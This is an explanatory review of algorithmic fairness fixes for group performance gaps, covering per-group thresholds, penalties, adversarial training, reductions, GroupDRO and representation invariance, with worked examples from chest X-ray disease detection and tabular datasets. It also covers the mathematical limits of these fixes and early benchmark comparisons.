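# The limits of algorithmic fairness fixes: what studies of post-processing and in-processing have found

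## What a group performance gap is and how the fixes work

Machine-learning models often work less well for some demographic groups than for others. A *group performance gap* is the difference between groups on a stated measure, such as the error rate. Researchers in the field of algorithmic fairness measure these gaps and have developed many methods for closing them. Most of these methods change how the model learns or adjust its outputs afterwards, and leave the data as it is.

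One well-documented performance gap is in disease detection from chest X-rays. For *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues trained a neural network on CheXpert, a public collection of scans from Stanford Hospital. The network gives each scan a score between 0 and 1 for each condition, and the user chooses a threshold above which the scan counts as positive. With the same threshold for all patients, the network detected 77 per cent of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) on White patients' scans and 71 per cent on Black patients' scans.

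A six-point difference matters because hospitals want to use such models for triage. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, point out that a patient wrongly labeled healthy drops down the queue for a clinician, whereas a patient labeled with the wrong disease still sees one, who can correct the mistake.

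Newer models still have the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. The model was as accurate as radiologists but had larger gaps between groups in how often it missed disease. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested classifiers built on current pretrained image models. On the CheXpert dataset, they misclassified sick Black patients as healthy about 10 percentage points more often than sick White patients. The difference between patients under 40 and the largest age group was 14 to 17 points. On a second dataset, the gaps were smaller and affected different groups, so finding a gap at one hospital doesn't establish that another hospital has one.

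Fixing this in software is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Collecting thousands more scans from an under-represented group takes time and the cooperation of hospitals, and a clinic that has bought a finished model usually cannot retrain it, but changing a threshold takes minutes. Cruz and Hardt (2023) note in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that a single implementation also works with any model that outputs a risk score.

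### Measuring a gap

Let Y be the truth about a scan (1 if it shows an effusion, 0 if not), R the model's score, Ŷ its yes-or-no decision and A the patient's group. For each group a:

- The true positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), the share of diseased scans that the model flags. The remainder are false negatives, or missed disease.
- The false positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), the share of disease-free scans that the model flags anyway.
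- The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is P(Y = 1 | A = a). In the CheXpert data it is 41 per cent for White patients and 33 per cent for Black patients.

The error rates in some X-ray studies, including that of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, are easy to misread because they are for the label "no finding" instead of a disease. A false positive is then a sick patient whom the model called healthy, so the false positive and false negative rates swap their usual meanings.

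The threshold sets both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, because lowering it makes the model flag more diseased scans and more healthy ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, from flagging no scans to flagging all of them. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random diseased scan scores higher than a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

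Glocker and colleagues found that the false positive rates for effusion also differed, at 21 per cent for White patients and 16 per cent for Black patients. The AUROC was 0.86 in both groups, so the network ranks scans about equally well in each, but the shared threshold is at a stricter point on Black patients' curve. Changing the threshold is a promising fix for such a gap. If one group's whole curve lay well below the other's, changing the threshold would not make the model any better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

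A score is calibrated within groups if P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and group a. For example, among the people in each group who get a predicted risk of 30 per cent, 30 per cent have the disease.

Even the best possible model makes some errors. If two patients have indistinguishable X-rays and only one is ill, no classifier that uses only the X-rays can reliably get both right. The lowest error that any predictor can achieve with the available inputs is called the *irreducible error*, or Bayes error, and it can differ between groups.

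### What the fixes aim for

A fix needs a target. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two existing objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and an equal percentage of unqualified applicants from the other. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In the effusion case, a model that flagged exactly the diseased scans would violate parity because it would flag 41 per cent of one group and 33 per cent of the other.

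Their alternative, *equalized odds*, compares only people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

*Equalized odds* requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, which a perfect predictor always achieves. *Equal opportunity* requires only equal true positive rates. In practice, developers often accept a small difference. Cruz and Hardt write this as a slack r, the most that either rate may differ between any two groups.

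All these criteria compare groups with each other. *Worst-group performance* is the model's performance on only the group it serves least well, and maximizing it is called minimax fairness. The choice of target matters because several of the criteria conflict when base rates differ between groups.

### Post-processing: a threshold for each group

Post-processing takes a trained model and changes what happens to its outputs. Hardt and colleagues set out the standard recipe:

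1. Run the model on a sample of people whose group and true outcome are on record.
2. Draw a separate ROC curve for each group.
3. Choose a target that every group can reach. For equal opportunity this is a true positive rate; for equalized odds it is a pair of rates. A developer who has put a cost on each kind of error picks the target with the lowest expected cost.
4. Read off the threshold t that takes each group to the target. From then on, flag a person in group a if the score exceeds that group's own threshold.

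The test set of Glocker and colleagues contains 2,746 scans of Black patients, 897 with an effusion and 1,849 without. Suppose a hospital lowers the threshold for this group until the true positive rate reaches 77 per cent, the rate for White patients. The resulting false positive rate cannot be determined from the published figures, so this example assumes that it rises from 16 to 22 per cent, which is plausible for an ROC curve of this shape.

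| Scans of Black patients | Shared threshold | Lower threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusions found (of 897) | 637 | 691 | +54 |
| Effusions missed | 260 | 206 | −54 |
| False alarms (of 1,849) | 296 | 407 | +111 |
| All scans flagged | 933 | 1,098 | +165 |

The hospital finds 54 more effusions because it now looks at 165 more scans, not because the model has improved. About two in three of the extra flags are wrong. The hospital also now treats some patients with identical scores differently, because it flags a scan that scores between the two thresholds if the patient is Black but not if the patient is White.

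Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm each type of error does. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* lists delayed diagnosis and treatment as the harms of missed cases, and anxiety, needless tests and wasted clinical resources as the harms of false alarms. For this reason, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who study X-ray triage models in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, call the operating point a clinical policy choice.

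In the example, the true positive rates now match, but the false positive rates differ slightly, at 22 and 21 per cent. The result therefore satisfies equal opportunity, which deterministic thresholds can always achieve when the ROC curves are continuous. It also satisfies equalized odds to within one percentage point.

Exact equalized odds is harder to achieve, because every group must be at the same point on the ROC plot, and two groups' curves may have no useful point in common. Hardt and colleagues solve this by giving a group two thresholds and adding randomisation. Scores above the upper threshold count as positive, scores below the lower one count as negative, and scores in between are classified at random with a set probability. By adjusting the thresholds and that probability, a developer can place a group anywhere between its ROC curve and the diagonal that represents guessing.

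The coin cannot give a group better results than its score allows. The groups' error rates can be equal only at a point that all of them can reach, so a group with a higher curve may have to accept worse results. In the example, one such point is a true positive rate of 77 per cent and a false positive rate of 22 per cent. White patients' false positive rate would then rise from 21 to 22 per cent, adding roughly 177 false alarms among their 17,692 scans without an effusion, and no more of their effusions would be found. Black patients would gain nothing. This is called *levelling down*, and many people find it morally objectionable.

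Some models output only yes or no, with no score to threshold. For these models, the method changes some of the answers at random, with a separate probability for each combination of group and answer.

Post-processing doesn't require access to the training process or the X-rays. Setting the thresholds requires a sample with scores, groups and true outcomes, and applying them requires knowing each new patient's group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues think these requirements are a serious problem in medicine. Thresholds set on small groups are unreliable, and each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, so two sexes, three racial groups and four age bands require 24. People also don't report their race consistently.

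### In-processing: changing the training

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. It looks for the model settings θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how wrong the model is on example i. Nothing in this formula refers to groups. Black patients contributed 5,596 of the 76,205 training scans that Glocker and colleagues took from CheXpert, about 7 per cent. A change to the model that helped the other 93 per cent slightly and hurt this 7 per cent a good deal more could still lower the average. In-processing methods alter the formula, or the procedure that solves it.

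The most direct alteration adds a penalty:

minimise over θ: average loss + λ × gap

The developer chooses λ, and a larger value shrinks the gap but raises average loss. Yes-or-no decisions flip abruptly as the model's settings change, so gradient-based training cannot reduce the gap directly. Developers usually penalise a stand-in instead, such as the correlation between score and group. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, object that such stand-ins enforce only a weaker condition than the intended one, and that many of these methods work with just one type of classifier. Because λ penalises the gap without capping it, the developer learns how large a gap remains only after training.

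An adversary replaces the hand-written penalty with a second network. In the version of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, this network receives the main model's output and learns to predict the person's group from it. Any success means that the output carries information about the group. The adversary's inputs determine the fairness criterion:

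- For demographic parity it receives the output alone.
- For equalized odds it receives the output and the true label, so that only information about the group beyond what the label already carries can help it.
- For equal opportunity it trains only on examples whose true label is positive.

The two networks train together. At each step the adversary's weights move so as to reduce its own loss, L_A. The main model, whose prediction loss is L_P, takes a gradient-descent step along

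∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

with all gradients taken in the main model's weights. ∇L_P alone would be ordinary training. Subtracting the projection removes the part of that step that would also help the adversary, and the α term pushes the adversary's loss up. Zhang and colleagues prove that equalized odds holds if even an optimal adversary does no better with the output than with the true label alone. They concede that the assumptions behind their convergence proof fail for most neural networks. A developer therefore has to measure the gap after training and cannot take it on trust.

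The *reductions* approach of Agarwal and colleagues turns the price back into a limit. It looks for the classifier with the lowest error among those that keep each group's rate within a chosen distance of the overall rate. For equalized odds, with ε as that distance:

minimise error, subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y)| ≤ ε for every a and y

The algorithm attaches a price λₖ to each constraint k, adds price times violation to the error, and adjusts the prices as it goes:

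1. Give every constraint the same price.
2. Convert the prices into a cost, for each training example, of predicting 0 or 1. If the price on missed disease in one group is high, a miss in that group becomes expensive.
3. Hand the examples and their costs to an ordinary learning algorithm, which returns a classifier.
4. Check that classifier against the constraints, and raise the price of those it violates.
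5. Repeat until no change of classifier or of prices would alter the total by more than a set tolerance.

The result is the collection of classifiers from all the rounds. For each new case, the software picks one at random and uses its answer, so this method can also decide cases partly by chance. The loop can use almost any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples, but it has to run that algorithm many times. The method covers demographic parity and equalized odds but not calibration, because calibration conditions on the model's own output and the method can't handle constraints of that form.

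*BiMi Sheets (2025)*, a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, warns that two groups can differ by up to twice the bound ε that the user enters. This is because the bound limits how far each group can be from the overall rate, so one group can be ε above that rate and another ε below it.

*GroupDRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, drops the comparison between groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average in ERM with a maximum:

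minimise over θ: the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss in g

During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight towards groups with high loss. It does not reward equal performance, so if one group is harder to predict even for the best available model, the gap remains even when the method works as intended. The groups need not be purely demographic. Sagawa and colleagues combine an attribute with the label, so that blond men, for example, form their own group when the task is to predict hair colour.

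A large network can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves almost no loss in any group and so nothing for worst-group training to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine worst-group training with strong regularisation or early stopping, both of which keep the network from fitting the training set perfectly.

These methods are several years old and still serve as yardsticks. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis (2026)* compares its own method with ERM, resampling, GroupDRO and an adversarial network, among others. They differ in what they demand of the user:

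| Method | Access to training | Group labels when fitting | Group of each new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | None | Yes, with true outcomes | Yes |
| Penalty on the gap | Yes, to change the loss | Yes | No |
| Adversary | Yes, and training must use gradients | Yes | No |
| Reductions | Yes, for repeated retraining | Yes | No |
| GroupDRO | Yes, to change the objective | Yes, on every training example | No |

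Of the fixes in the table, a hospital that buys its model can use only thresholds. A lender that trains its own model can change the training, but it cannot set thresholds by race if it cannot ask applicants for their race. None of the fixes in the table work for a developer who has no group labels at all.

### Pre-processing is different from new data

*Pre-processing* changes the existing data before training. A developer might give scans of Black patients more weight, sample them more often, or transform the inputs so that they reveal less about a patient's group. A *data remedy* adds something the dataset lacked: more patients, better labels, a more informative measurement, or a different outcome for the model to predict. Studies often call both "data-based", which obscures this difference even though it matters most for what the two approaches can achieve.

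Giving each of the 5,596 training scans of Black patients ten times the weight makes them count as 55,960 scans in training, but they still show the same patients. If none of those patients had a particular unusual form of the disease, the reweighted scans won't show it either. Reweighting can correct the balance between groups in the average loss, which makes it closely related to the in-processing methods. The reductions algorithm also reweights examples, but does so repeatedly and in response to the gap it measures.

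Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that the labels in large X-ray datasets come from software that reads radiologists' reports, and that its accuracy in different groups was unknown. Clinicians also miss disease more often in some groups. If a report overlooked an effusion, reweighting gives the wrong label more influence, whereas a second reading by a radiologist could correct it. Similarly, rearranging existing X-rays can't lower the irreducible error of a model that uses only those X-rays, but adding a more informative test might.

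Training on synthetic images falls between pre-processing and collecting new data. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* describes classifiers trained partly on computer-generated X-rays. If the generator was trained only on scans that the classifier already has, its images rework existing information and the method is closer to pre-processing. A generator trained on scans from other hospitals' patients may add new information.

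## What mathematics says the fixes can and cannot do

### A threshold moves a group along its own curve

A threshold determines how far down the model's ranking the hospital flags people. Changing a group's threshold moves the group to another point on its own ROC curve. The curve and the AUROC don't change, because they depend only on the ranking.

Randomised thresholds can take a group below its ROC curve but never above it, which limits what exact equalized odds can achieve. Hardt and colleagues conclude that, at each false positive rate, the group with the lowest curve sets the best result that all groups can share.

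Suppose that at a false positive rate of 20 per cent, a model detects 85 per cent of disease cases in one group and 70 per cent in another. Equalized odds at that false positive rate would mean detecting 70 per cent of cases in both groups.

If the curves cross, both groups can lose. In this invented example, straight lines join the points of each curve:

| False positive rate | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group 2 | Best shared rate |
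|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

In one example, the AUROC is 0.80 for group 1 and 0.83 for group 2, but the area under the shared ROC curve is 0.79. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) states the general result that post-processing for equalized odds gives performance no better than that of the weakest group, and often worse.

In practice, equalized odds may worsen predictions only for the group that is easier to predict. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, computed the best equalized-odds rules for two income datasets and for COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants and whether they reoffended. They scored each rule by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In all ten random splits of each dataset, the harder-to-predict group did as well under exact equalized odds as under any other threshold rule. Relaxing the requirement helped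 only the easier-to-predict group.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a developer who wants better results has to build a better model for the worst-served group. That incentive is of little use to a hospital that bought its model rather than building it.

### Three sources of error

In-processing can do something that thresholds can't. It changes the model, and so it can raise a group's curve. How much there is to gain depends on why the model makes mistakes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. Then, for squared error:

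expected error in group a = estimator bias + estimator variance + irreducible error

- Estimator bias is the squared distance between the average prediction of all those models and the best possible prediction. It is high if, for example, the model is too simple to fit both groups and training favours the larger one. The term has nothing to do with prejudice.
- Estimator variance is how widely the individual models scatter around their average. It tends to be high for groups with few training examples.
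- Irreducible error is what remains even for the best possible predictor.

A similar formula holds for the plain error rate, except that scatter sometimes lowers it. When the typical model's prediction for a patient is wrong, a model that predicts differently is correct.

The group performance gap is the difference between two groups' sums of estimator bias, estimator variance and irreducible error. In-processing can change the bias and variance. Giving a small group more weight may reduce its estimator bias, and regularisation may reduce its variance. No training objective can change the irreducible error, which depends on how much information the inputs contain about the outcome.

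In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) likewise point out that a group's share of the training data can affect the first two terms but never the third. They discuss an X-ray study by Larrazabal and colleagues in which models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including collapsed lung. One possible reason is that breast tissue obscures part of the chest in a frontal X-ray. If so, more X-rays of the same kind would not close that gap.

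Now suppose that the lowest achievable error is 10 per cent in an easier group and 20 per cent in a harder one, and that ordinary training reaches 12 and 30 per cent:

| | Error, easier group | Error, harder group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
| Best possible model | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Equal errors | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

Replacing an ordinarily trained model with the best possible one helps both groups, and in-processing might achieve part of that improvement. But to close the remaining 10-point gap, the developer has to add 100 mistakes for every 1,000 people in the easier group, and nobody in the harder group benefits.

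Chen and colleagues prove the general result that if two groups' irreducible errors differ, no model can have equal expected errors for them without extra estimator bias or variance, or new information about the people it classifies. The best possible model has neither estimator bias nor variance, so its entire error gap is the difference in irreducible error, and only adding one of those two terms can offset it. Randomised post-processing, for instance, works by adding variance to one group's decisions.

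This argument is about overall error. It doesn't apply to true or false positive rates taken separately, because a developer can trade one against the other. In the effusion example, a lower threshold for Black patients closed the gap in true positive rates even though the irreducible error stayed the same. So a gap in true positive rates alone is weak evidence that one group is harder to predict.

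### Calibration conflicts with equalized odds

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the risk score behind the dataset of that name, labeled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both findings can be true, and some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when base rates differ between groups.

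*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people in the positive class have the same average score in both groups, and so do people in the negative class. It proves that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. All three can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

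Smola and Smola give a proof that needs only averages. Let m₁ be the average score of truly positive people and m₀ that of truly negative people. A calibrated score has an average equal to the group's base rate p, so:

p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

If m₁ and m₀ are the same in groups a and b, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives:

p_a − p_b = (p_a − p_b)(m₁ − m₀)

When the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this is possible only if every positive person scores 1 and every negative person scores 0.

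Suppose two groups have base rates of 40 and 20 per cent, and in both the average score is 0.7 for people with a positive outcome and 0.2 for people with a negative one. The average score in the first group is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, which matches its base rate. In the second group it is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30, so the score overstates that group's risk by 10 percentage points on average.

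In 2017 Chouldechova proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions, which *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) restates. When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect classifier can't have the same error rates in both and also have each of its answers, yes or no, be as likely to be correct in one group as in the other. Suppose the base rates are 40 per cent and 20 per cent, and the classifier flags 80 per cent of truly positive people and 20 per cent of truly negative people in each group. Of the people it flags, 73 per cent are truly positive in the first group and 50 per cent in the second.

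A hospital can still keep a calibrated risk score and equalise the error rates of its decisions across groups by setting a different threshold for each group. The doctor then sees correct probabilities for both groups but acts on them differently, perhaps ordering a test at 25 per cent risk for a patient in one group and at 35 per cent for a patient in the other.

Adding more criteria doesn't settle which one matters. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of criteria and still fail another, so passing a checklist does not prove equal treatment. However, their definition counts any difference in the average of some function of the data as a failed criterion, and many such differences would not concern anyone.

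### What demographic parity costs

Zhao and Gordon put a number on the conflict between demographic parity and accuracy. They prove that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates:

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The reason is simple counting. A model that flags 30 per cent of a group in which 40 per cent are positive must be wrong about at least 10 per cent of that group. With base rates of 40 and 20 per cent, the smallest possible errors are:

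| Share flagged in both groups | Error, base rate 40% | Error, base rate 20% | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Flagging more than 40 per cent or fewer than 20 per cent makes the sum larger. The developer can choose how to split the errors between the groups but can't eliminate them, and at least one group must have an error rate of 10 per cent or more. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the groups. If one group is small, a developer who looks only at average error could put nearly all of the error on that group without noticing.

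For many real models, though, the bound is too weak to matter. In the effusion data, the base rates are 41 and 33 per cent, so under parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 8 percentage points. The published rates imply that the network's error rates are about 22 and 20 per cent, which already add up to 42. Parity might still reduce accuracy there, but this theorem doesn't show that it would. The bound matters most when the model is accurate and the base rates differ widely.

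### When post-processing is as good as anything else

Changing a model's thresholds can't raise its ROC curve, but post-processing is sometimes the best fix available. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a model outputs the true probability of a positive outcome given the inputs and the group, then some equalized-odds rule based only on that score and the group is at least as accurate as any other predictor that satisfies equalized odds. Retraining the model with an equalized-odds constraint therefore could not produce a more accurate one.

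The proof works because nothing else about a person helps predict the outcome once the true probability is known. It starts with any fair classifier that uses all the inputs, and replaces the classifier's answer for each new person with its answer for a random person from the same group with the same score. The resulting classifier has the same error rates in each group as the original, but depends only on score and group.

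Real models are never exactly right, so Hardt and colleagues also give a bound for approximate scores. Let d be the largest gap, across all thresholds, groups and true outcomes, between the share of people whose model score is above the threshold and the share whose ideal score is above it. Post-processing the model's score instead of the ideal score then adds at most 2√2 × d to the expected loss. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and d is 0.01, the error rate after post-processing is within about 2.8 percentage points of the best possible fair error rate.

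Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which post-processing fails badly. In one instance, half of all people have a positive outcome, a person's group matches the outcome 95 per cent of the time, and one other feature matches it 90 per cent of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier uses group alone, since group is the better guide whenever the two disagree. Everyone in a group therefore gets the same answer, and post-processing cannot tell them apart. It can reach equalized odds only by treating everybody alike, which gives an error rate of 50 per cent. A classifier that used the other feature instead would satisfy equalized odds with an error rate of 10 per cent.

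A probability score avoids this failure, as the four kinds of people in the example show:

| Group | Other feature | True probability of a positive outcome | Most accurate answer | Fair answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 68% | Yes | No |
| 0 | 1 | 32% | No | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | No | No |

The most accurate answers don't depend on the other feature, but the probabilities do. A threshold of 80 per cent for group 1 and 20 per cent for group 0 recovers the fair classifier exactly. The theorem of Hardt and colleagues therefore still holds. It requires a score close to the true probabilities, and a yes-or-no classifier can be as accurate as possible without providing one.

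Training for probabilities with squared loss isn't always enough. In another example from Woodworth and colleagues, the model can use only one feature. It picks group membership and discards the other feature, so post-processing again lacks the information it needs. Post-processing therefore depends on whether the score still contains the information that a fair decision needs. A flexible model with plenty of data and a suitable loss probably keeps most of it. A short checklist or a heavily simplified model may not, in which case the developer has to build fairness into training. Cruz and Hardt's large test on tabular data offers evidence about which case is more common.

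Woodworth and colleagues recommend combining in-processing with post-processing by training a model under an approximate fairness constraint, then correcting the remaining disparity on fresh data. They also point out that nobody can guarantee exact equality between groups from a finite sample. If one group has two sick patients and another has three, the observed true positive rates can match only at 0 or 100 per cent.

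### Removing group information from the model

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and computes its prediction from that. Researchers have found that they can often read a patient's sex or race from the representations of medical models. A natural idea is to train the network so that this is no longer possible, for example with an adversary that tries to guess the group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, argue that this can create new bias, and that much depends on which of two goals the developer pursues:

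- *Marginal invariance* means that representations have the same distribution in every group.
- *Class-conditional invariance* means that they have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true outcome.

Predictions computed from the representation share its invariance. Marginal invariance therefore guarantees demographic parity, with the drawbacks described above. Class-conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds, which conflicts with calibration.

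When base rates differ between groups, a useful classifier can't equalise both the rate of positive decisions and the true and false positive rates. A group's representations are a mixture of those of its positive and negative members, in proportions set by the base rate. If positive members are represented the same way in both groups, and so are negative members, the mixtures can match only if positive and negative people look alike, which makes the representation useless for prediction. Smola and Smola prove this and also give a minimum for the remaining differences in yes-or-no decisions. The difference in positive decision rates plus the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates must be at least the base-rate difference multiplied by the gap between the true and false positive rates. With base rates of 40 and 20 per cent, a classifier with a true positive rate of 80 per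 cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent must have differences totalling at least 12 percentage points.

Class-conditional invariance can also hide real clinical differences. If sick patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease than those in another, the network has to map patients of differing severity to the same representation.

Parikh and colleagues tested both goals on five tabular datasets and on two chest X-ray tasks from CheXpert, edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). In the main test they made the problem harder by removing half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate, or from women in the X-ray tasks. They enforced invariance with a method called fair normalizing flows and trained each model three times. The averages were as follows, with equalized-odds gaps in percentage points:

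| Task | AUROC: ERM | AUROC: marginal | AUROC: class-conditional | Gap: ERM | Gap: marginal | Gap: class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwan credit (default) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
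| Edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Marginal invariance cut the demographic parity gap, as intended, to between 1 and 5 points on every task, from as much as 43 points under ERM. On the five tabular datasets, it also lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19, and it widened the equalized-odds gap on four of them.

On the X-ray tasks, however, marginal invariance lowered AUROC by only 0.01 and roughly halved the equalized-odds gap, which is hard to reconcile with a general warning against it. One likely reason is that ordinary training had stored far more information about sex than the task needed. A separate classifier could predict a patient's sex from the ordinary representation with an AUROC of 0.98, even among patients with the same diagnosis. After marginal alignment, that fell to about 0.64, so the method had also moved most of the way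 towards class-conditional invariance. On the Dutch data, by contrast, group information among people with the same outcome rose slightly. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits because those studies' methods removed only some of the group information.

The tabular result also depends on the threshold. The table uses a threshold chosen on validation data to balance the two kinds of error. At the default threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance widened the equalized-odds gap only on the Dutch data, and on Adult the gap fell from 39 points to 6. This shows little success, because the aligned model flagged few people at that threshold on Adult, Taiwan credit and COMPAS, and a model that flags almost nobody will have small gaps anyway.

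Class-conditional invariance looks much better in the table, with smaller gaps on six of the seven tasks and almost no loss of AUROC. The exception, Communities and Crime, has only 400 test examples. But the run-by-run results in the paper's appendix don't match these averages. For Adult, the appendix shows class-conditional gaps of 41, 41 and 48 points, while the main results give an average of 8. For COMPAS, it shows 12 points in every run, while the main results give 4. If the appendix is right, the method made the Adult gap worse and helped COMPAS only a little. The marginal invariance figures match in both places, so the evidence that it can do harm on tabular data is stronger than the evidence that class-conditional invariance helps there.

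Calibration worsened under both invariance goals. Parikh and colleagues compared how far average predicted risk was from the actual rate in each group. For edema, the difference between the groups rose from 1 point under ERM to 10 under marginal invariance and 7 under class-conditional invariance.

One argument for class-conditional invariance, independent of the disputed figures, is that it still holds if a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same in those who have it. Marginal invariance breaks in that case. When Parikh and colleagues trained models on equal base rates and tested them on increasingly unequal ones, the demographic parity gap under marginal invariance grew from 2 to 19 points, while the equalized-odds gap under class-conditional invariance stayed between 3 and 5. They suggest adjusting thresholds after training when a developer doesn't need the representation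 to be invariant.

### How close real models are to the limit

Several of these results depend on the lowest achievable error, which developers rarely know. If a model's error is far above that level, in-processing or more data could help the worse-served group without hurting anyone. If it is already close, closing the gap between groups means making predictions worse for the better-served group, unless someone finds better inputs.

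Chen and colleagues explain why this is hard to measure. Retraining a model on resampled data gives an estimate of its variance in each group, but separating estimator bias from irreducible error requires knowing the best possible predictor. For inputs as complex as images, no method is guaranteed to find the irreducible error without further assumptions about the data. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) likewise notes that experiments often can't estimate bias or irreducible error directly. Comparing two models is easier because both face the same irreducible error, which cancels out. The comparison shows which model is better for a group, but not how much a third model could improve on them.

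Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, estimated an upper bound on the accuracy that any classifier could reach at a given equalized-odds gap on some small tabular datasets, and compared the accuracy of existing fixes with that bound. On Adult and COMPAS, the reductions method and a newer post-processing method came close to the bound, so a better algorithm could have improved on them only slightly.

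Wang and colleagues then erased 10, 50 or 70 per cent of the feature values for women in Adult and for Black defendants in COMPAS, and 10 per cent for everyone else. As more values went missing, the bound fell, and so did the accuracy of the reductions method. They treated each dataset as the whole population, training and testing on the same records, so the small gap they found does not include the error that comes from having too few examples of a group.

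## Head-to-head comparisons on tabular data

Most comparisons of fairness methods use tabular data, in which each row is a person and each column is a fact such as age, occupation or number of arrests. Wang and colleagues found that two good methods came close to the theoretical limit on two small tabular datasets. Their result doesn't show which method a developer should pick or whether the elaborate ones are worth the trouble, and for years the published comparisons were a poor guide to both questions.

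### Why early comparisons misled

Papers that propose a fairness method usually report that it beats earlier ones, but the comparison means little if the methods ran on differently prepared data. In *FFB*, a benchmark of in-processing methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found that the accuracies earlier papers had reported on the Adult income dataset differed by up to 17 percentage points. That much variation would hide a two- or three-point drop in accuracy caused by a fairness method.

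Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt at a consistent comparison in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. They ran variants of four methods on five datasets, with the same data preparation and the same ten random splits into training and test data for every method. No method was consistently best, and small choices mattered a lot. For instance, recording race as "White" or "not White" instead of in several categories made one pre-processing method more accurate when paired with a particular type of classifier. Fairness scores also varied a surprising amount between splits, though one of the datasets had only 118 rows.

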